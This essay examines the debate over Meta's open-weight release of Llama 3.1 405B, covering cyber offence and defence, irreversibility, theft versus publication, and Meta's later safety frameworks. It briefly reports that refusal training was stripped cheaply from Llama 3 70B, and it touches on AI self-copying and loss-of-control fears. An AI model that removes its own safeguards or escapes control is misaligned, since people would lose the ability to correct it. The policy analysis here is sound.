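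Mowshowitz thought the example proved the opposite. He replied that Meta can protect its networks because it has better tools than the spammers, and that giving everyone the same model removes that advantage. He also saw no reason to assume that extra computing power would decide who wins. And many harms have no obvious defender who, like Meta, controls the place where the attack happens.

Extra computing power does help with one important task, searching software for flaws. A company that can run more copies of a model can search more of its code, and it can start before the software is on sale. In 2024 this was mostly a hope, and Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that AI beat traditional methods at finding flaws in real programs. By late 2026 people were using AI to find flaws on a large scale, including in Linux. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),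 said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but he did not credit open models in particular.

Attackers caught up with defenders within weeks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that software makers were already releasing patches at record rates in September, while observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking software that is now widely available, combined with "cheap,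 capable open models or illegal API resellers". Much of that software was originally meant to help defenders test their own systems.

In a July 2024 exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said that most attackers who used AI were using GPT-4, and that the 405B might be the first open model they would prefer. The NCSC's report supports his expectation about open models in general. The attackers it describes are less likely to have been using the 405B, since newer open models were cheaper and better by then. Keeping every model closed would not have stopped them entirely, because some were buying illegal access to closed models.

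The NCSC's findings count against the letter's prediction, at least for now. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the agency argued that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but if a hospital's agent shuts down the wrong server, it causes the kind of disruption the hospital was trying to prevent. Giving defenders the same model, or more computers to run it on, does not remove that difference.

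But the agency also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Many victims evidently needed to install patches and protect their passwords more than they needed a better model. This weakens both the letter and Mowshowitz's reply, because a defender with superior AI is still exposed if nobody applies the suggested fixes.

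Open weights offer defenders some things that a closed service may not. A company can search confidential code without sending it to anyone. Security staff can also turn off filters that mistake their work for an attack. Such mistakes are a real nuisance if Llama Guard's 10% rate of wrongly blocked requests is typical. Attackers get the same freedom, though, whereas the owner of a closed model could give it only to vetted security teams. That option grew more valuable in December 2026, when the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* warned of such a change among frontier models. The owners of the strongest closed models can let defenders use them before attackers have anything as good.

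## Objections to a release that cannot be undone

The owner of a closed model can also withdraw it. If somebody later discovers that the model gives real help with making a weapon, the owner can retrain it, close the accounts involved or shut down the service. Meta cannot do any of this with the copies of the 405B that people have downloaded, because it cannot recall them.

A company that publishes weights has to allow for everything people may later get the model to do, including things nobody has discovered yet. Mowshowitz argued that Meta should have tested "the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist in the future", meaning the model plus whatever tools and training people add to it. People can keep adding these for years after the release, and the gains may be as large as those Google researchers got on hacking tests.

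In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish said his group had stripped the refusal training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents, and he expected that doing the same to the 405B would not cost much. OpenAI was about to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, and they might also train it to misbehave, but OpenAI could shut down an obviously malicious version. Ladish thought the biggest difference between the two was that Meta could not do this with Llama.

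Zuckerberg presented the same permanence as a benefit to developers. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), he wrote that organisations do not want a supplier who can "even stop serving them entirely". Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy of the 405B, so a company that has one does not face that risk. But Meta could not limit this protection to honest users.

How much the permanence matters depends on how bad an undiscovered danger could be. Let p be the chance that a model turns out to be dangerous after release, and H the harm that its owner could have prevented by withdrawing it. Publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the extra benefit of openness, B, is large enough that

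B > p × H.

Mowshowitz's confidence in the 405B implies that p, the chance of harm, is below 1%. Even at 1%, the release is justified if its benefit exceeds a hundredth of the harm. The 405B's usefulness to researchers and startups could easily outweigh a 1% chance of more convincing phishing emails, but not a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic.

### Critics who accepted this release

Several people who made this objection were content with the release itself. Mowshowitz wrote that he was "fine with this release" and, leaving aside national security, thought it directly good for the world. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had looked forward to the release and praised it. According to Mowshowitz, Critch also warned that the day was approaching when publishing a frontier model would be irresponsible and dangerous.

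There was less reason to worry about releasing Llama 3.1 405B because people already had experience with similar models. OpenAI had offered GPT-4 as a closed service since March 2023, so people had spent 16 months trying to misuse it before anyone could download a comparable model. If they had caused serious enough harm, OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4.

Zuckerberg expected future Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. If Meta had then published the best model in the world, this safety margin would have disappeared, because nobody would have seen an equally capable closed model in use first. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told Casey Newton of Platformer that the next big advances would come from solving problems in several steps, getting to know the user, and acting on the user's behalf online. These abilities overlapped with the ones that Newton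 thought might make open release harder to defend.

Mowshowitz therefore aimed most of his criticism at the policy. He would have called the release wholly good if Zuckerberg had accepted some limit on what Meta should release, even a distant one. Instead, Mowshowitz read Zuckerberg's letter as a pledge to keep publishing models whatever happened. He predicted that one of Meta's models would eventually be dangerous, and that tests like those of 2024 would very probably miss the danger. He also worried that each release would pressure other companies to hurry and leave governments fewer ways to intervene later.

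Mowshowitz overstated his case when he wrote that Zuckerberg did not even mention catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg's letter does refer to fears that models might copy themselves or pursue goals "to the detriment of humanity". He answered these fears with his general argument about outside scrutiny, but that answer is weak because scrutiny helps only if someone finds the problem in time.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told Time that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to get lucky every time. He said a virus can kill within days, but deploying a treatment can take years. This is a good reason to expect H to be large for biological weapons. It is a weaker reason for the software flaws discussed earlier, which a company can often patch in days.

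### Replies to the objection

Joshua Saxe replied for Meta that his team had published its security tests. His reply was about the 405B and did not address what Meta would do with a stronger model.

A better reply came from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He pointed out that many mainstream organisations had said models of this class should be considered dangerous, often around the time of GPT-4's release and in some cases within the previous nine months, but had since softened. If critics had got their way then, they would have blocked a release that Mowshowitz and Critch welcomed. Ball's examples are good evidence that people are bad at predicting where the danger begins. But that uncertainty is also a reason for a company to be careful about a step it cannot reverse, and it is not evidence that stronger models will be safe.

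On 30 July 2024, a week after the release, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published a report on models with widely available weights. It looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

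The NTIA's approach was reasonable for the 405B, given how little evidence of harm there was. But if evidence of danger came from a stronger model that people had already downloaded, a government could block the next release but could not undo that one. The approach works best when companies first offer models of similar ability as closed services, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.

Few of these critics wanted to ban open models. Mowshowitz did not object to the 70B model and said the real argument was about whether there should be an upper limit. Anthropic took a similar position two years later. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 open letter supporting open-weight models and published its own position three days later. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated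 for a ban on open-weights models".

### Theft, publication and China

Zuckerberg defended open release by claiming that China would steal the best American models even if their owners kept them closed. He recommended that American companies publish their models and work closely with the US government and its allies to help them use each advance first.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thought releasing the 405B was beneficial but rejected Zuckerberg's argument that Chinese spies could steal it anyway. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Heim said that theft and publication are fundamentally different. A thief keeps stolen technology hidden to exploit it, while publication gives it to the whole world. He also asked about attackers other than states. This is the stronger objection, because Zuckerberg's argument doesn't apply to a fraud gang or a terrorist group, which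 could not have stolen the weights from Meta but can download them.

Heim also disputed that theft was inevitable. He thought weights were easier to protect than code or research ideas, because they are so large. The 405B's 810 gigabytes do fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive, as Zuckerberg suggested. But sending them out over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes

810 × 8,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 64,800 seconds,

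or 18 hours. A company can limit or watch for transfers of that size, and it can keep thumb drives away from the machines that hold the weights. An employee could describe a secret training method in an email. Heim admitted that protecting weights would not be easy, and Mowshowitz agreed with Zuckerberg that the companies' security was "woefully inadequate". They drew the opposite conclusion from it, that the companies should improve their security.

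Mowshowitz added that Zuckerberg's premise, if true, would be a reason not to build dangerous models at all. If nobody can keep a model from being stolen, the last chance to prevent its misuse comes before anyone trains it. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the 405B was not dangerous, but he meant his argument about espionage to apply to later models too.

There is good evidence that people in China used Llama, including for purposes Meta had banned. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions. Meta said the work was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Mowshowitz had predicted in July that Meta's conditions would not stop people, "especially those overseas including in China".

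This example does not show that the 405B gave China much help, because the researchers had used a far smaller and older model. DeepSeek also built on Llama when it trained a 70B version on R1's outputs, but that transferred knowledge from a Chinese model to an American one. The software entrepreneur Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, was certain in July 2024 that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 by itself. DeepSeek proved him right within five months. It is harder to say how much Meta's long technical paper and published weights sped up that work. Mowshowitz feared that helping rivals would be the release's largest effect, and the success of Chinese models fits his prediction and Breitman's equally well.

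In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that there was little point in withholding American models from China. By August 2026 he was concerned that developers everywhere might be using Chinese models. He presented American open models as a way to challenge those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support the effort, according to Fortune (2026).

### What became of the commitment

Spisak told Sequoia Capital that Zuckerberg was "pretty committed" to open releases, which left room for Meta to change its policy. But he gave no condition under which Meta would stop, and the letter contains none either.

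In February 2025, Meta set the kind of limit Mowshowitz had wanted Zuckerberg to accept. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta later updated, sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would not release it before reducing the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not prevent this, Meta would stop developing it.

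The framework was weaker on how Meta would make a risky model safe enough to publish. Its examples included fine-tuning, filters against misuse and blocking users in certain countries. These measures work for a closed service, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model, run it without filters and copy it across borders. Releasing a model in stages, another of the framework's examples, is more useful because Meta can stop before it publishes the weights.

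In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, the larger with 400 billion weights. It also announced a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion, which it was using to teach the others. Spisak had recommended the 405B as a "massive teacher" for everyone's models, but Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, its largest teacher model.

Zuckerberg made the change of policy explicit in July, when he wrote in a memo on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that safety concerns would require Meta to be "rigorous" about what it open-sourced. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he also acknowledged a possible shift on an earnings call, though he played it down. He told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. Spisak had played down this concern about competition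 in 2024. A Meta spokesperson said the company would continue to train both open and closed models.

Meta then launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a closed model in April 2026. At the same time, it published a revised safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as significantly more rigorous. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had called most loss-of-control scenarios "science fiction".

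Open releases resumed in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop. Zuckerberg also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board could help with the problem of competition if it is willing to delay a release that Meta wants. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, still called for a pause, and asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people. His objection applies to building superintelligence at all, whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

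Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The extra training protects ordinary users, but Ladish's 50-cent experiment suggests that it will not delay a determined attacker for long.

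The model is also much easier to run in private than the 405B was. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per weight, the model fills 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes, and the computers read about 42 gigabytes to produce a token. Each reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so if they take turns they can produce up to 28 tokens a second. The 405B uses all its weights for every token and could produce only about three a second on the same computers. Nobody can cut off someone who runs the model on two computers at home, whereas in 2024 most people who wanted to use the 405B needed a rented server or a hosting company, which could cut off a customer it caught breaking the law.

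Mowshowitz predicted that Meta would keep publishing until someone stopped it, and its record since 2024 has proved him wrong. He had allowed for this, hoping that the letter was "Cheap Talk" and that Zuckerberg might hold something back later. It is unclear how much safety had to do with the change, given what Zuckerberg told investors about competitors. Meta also never had to decide whether to publish the weights of the industry's most advanced model, the choice that worried the critics most, because Llama did not become that model in 2025 or afterwards. Nobody knows whether Zuckerberg would have published the weights if it had.

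### Spisak at Reflection AI

Spisak's new employer, Reflection AI, competes with Meta in open models. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it presents itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. Its Beam model has 501 billion weights and came out in the same month as Muse Spark Open.

Both models trail the best Chinese ones, so the irreversibility objection is weaker for Reflection and Meta than for a company in the lead. Even if Beam proved dangerous and Reflection could recall it, people could still download a stronger Chinese model. The objection now applies mainly to companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, because their next releases could give the public abilities that no earlier open model had.
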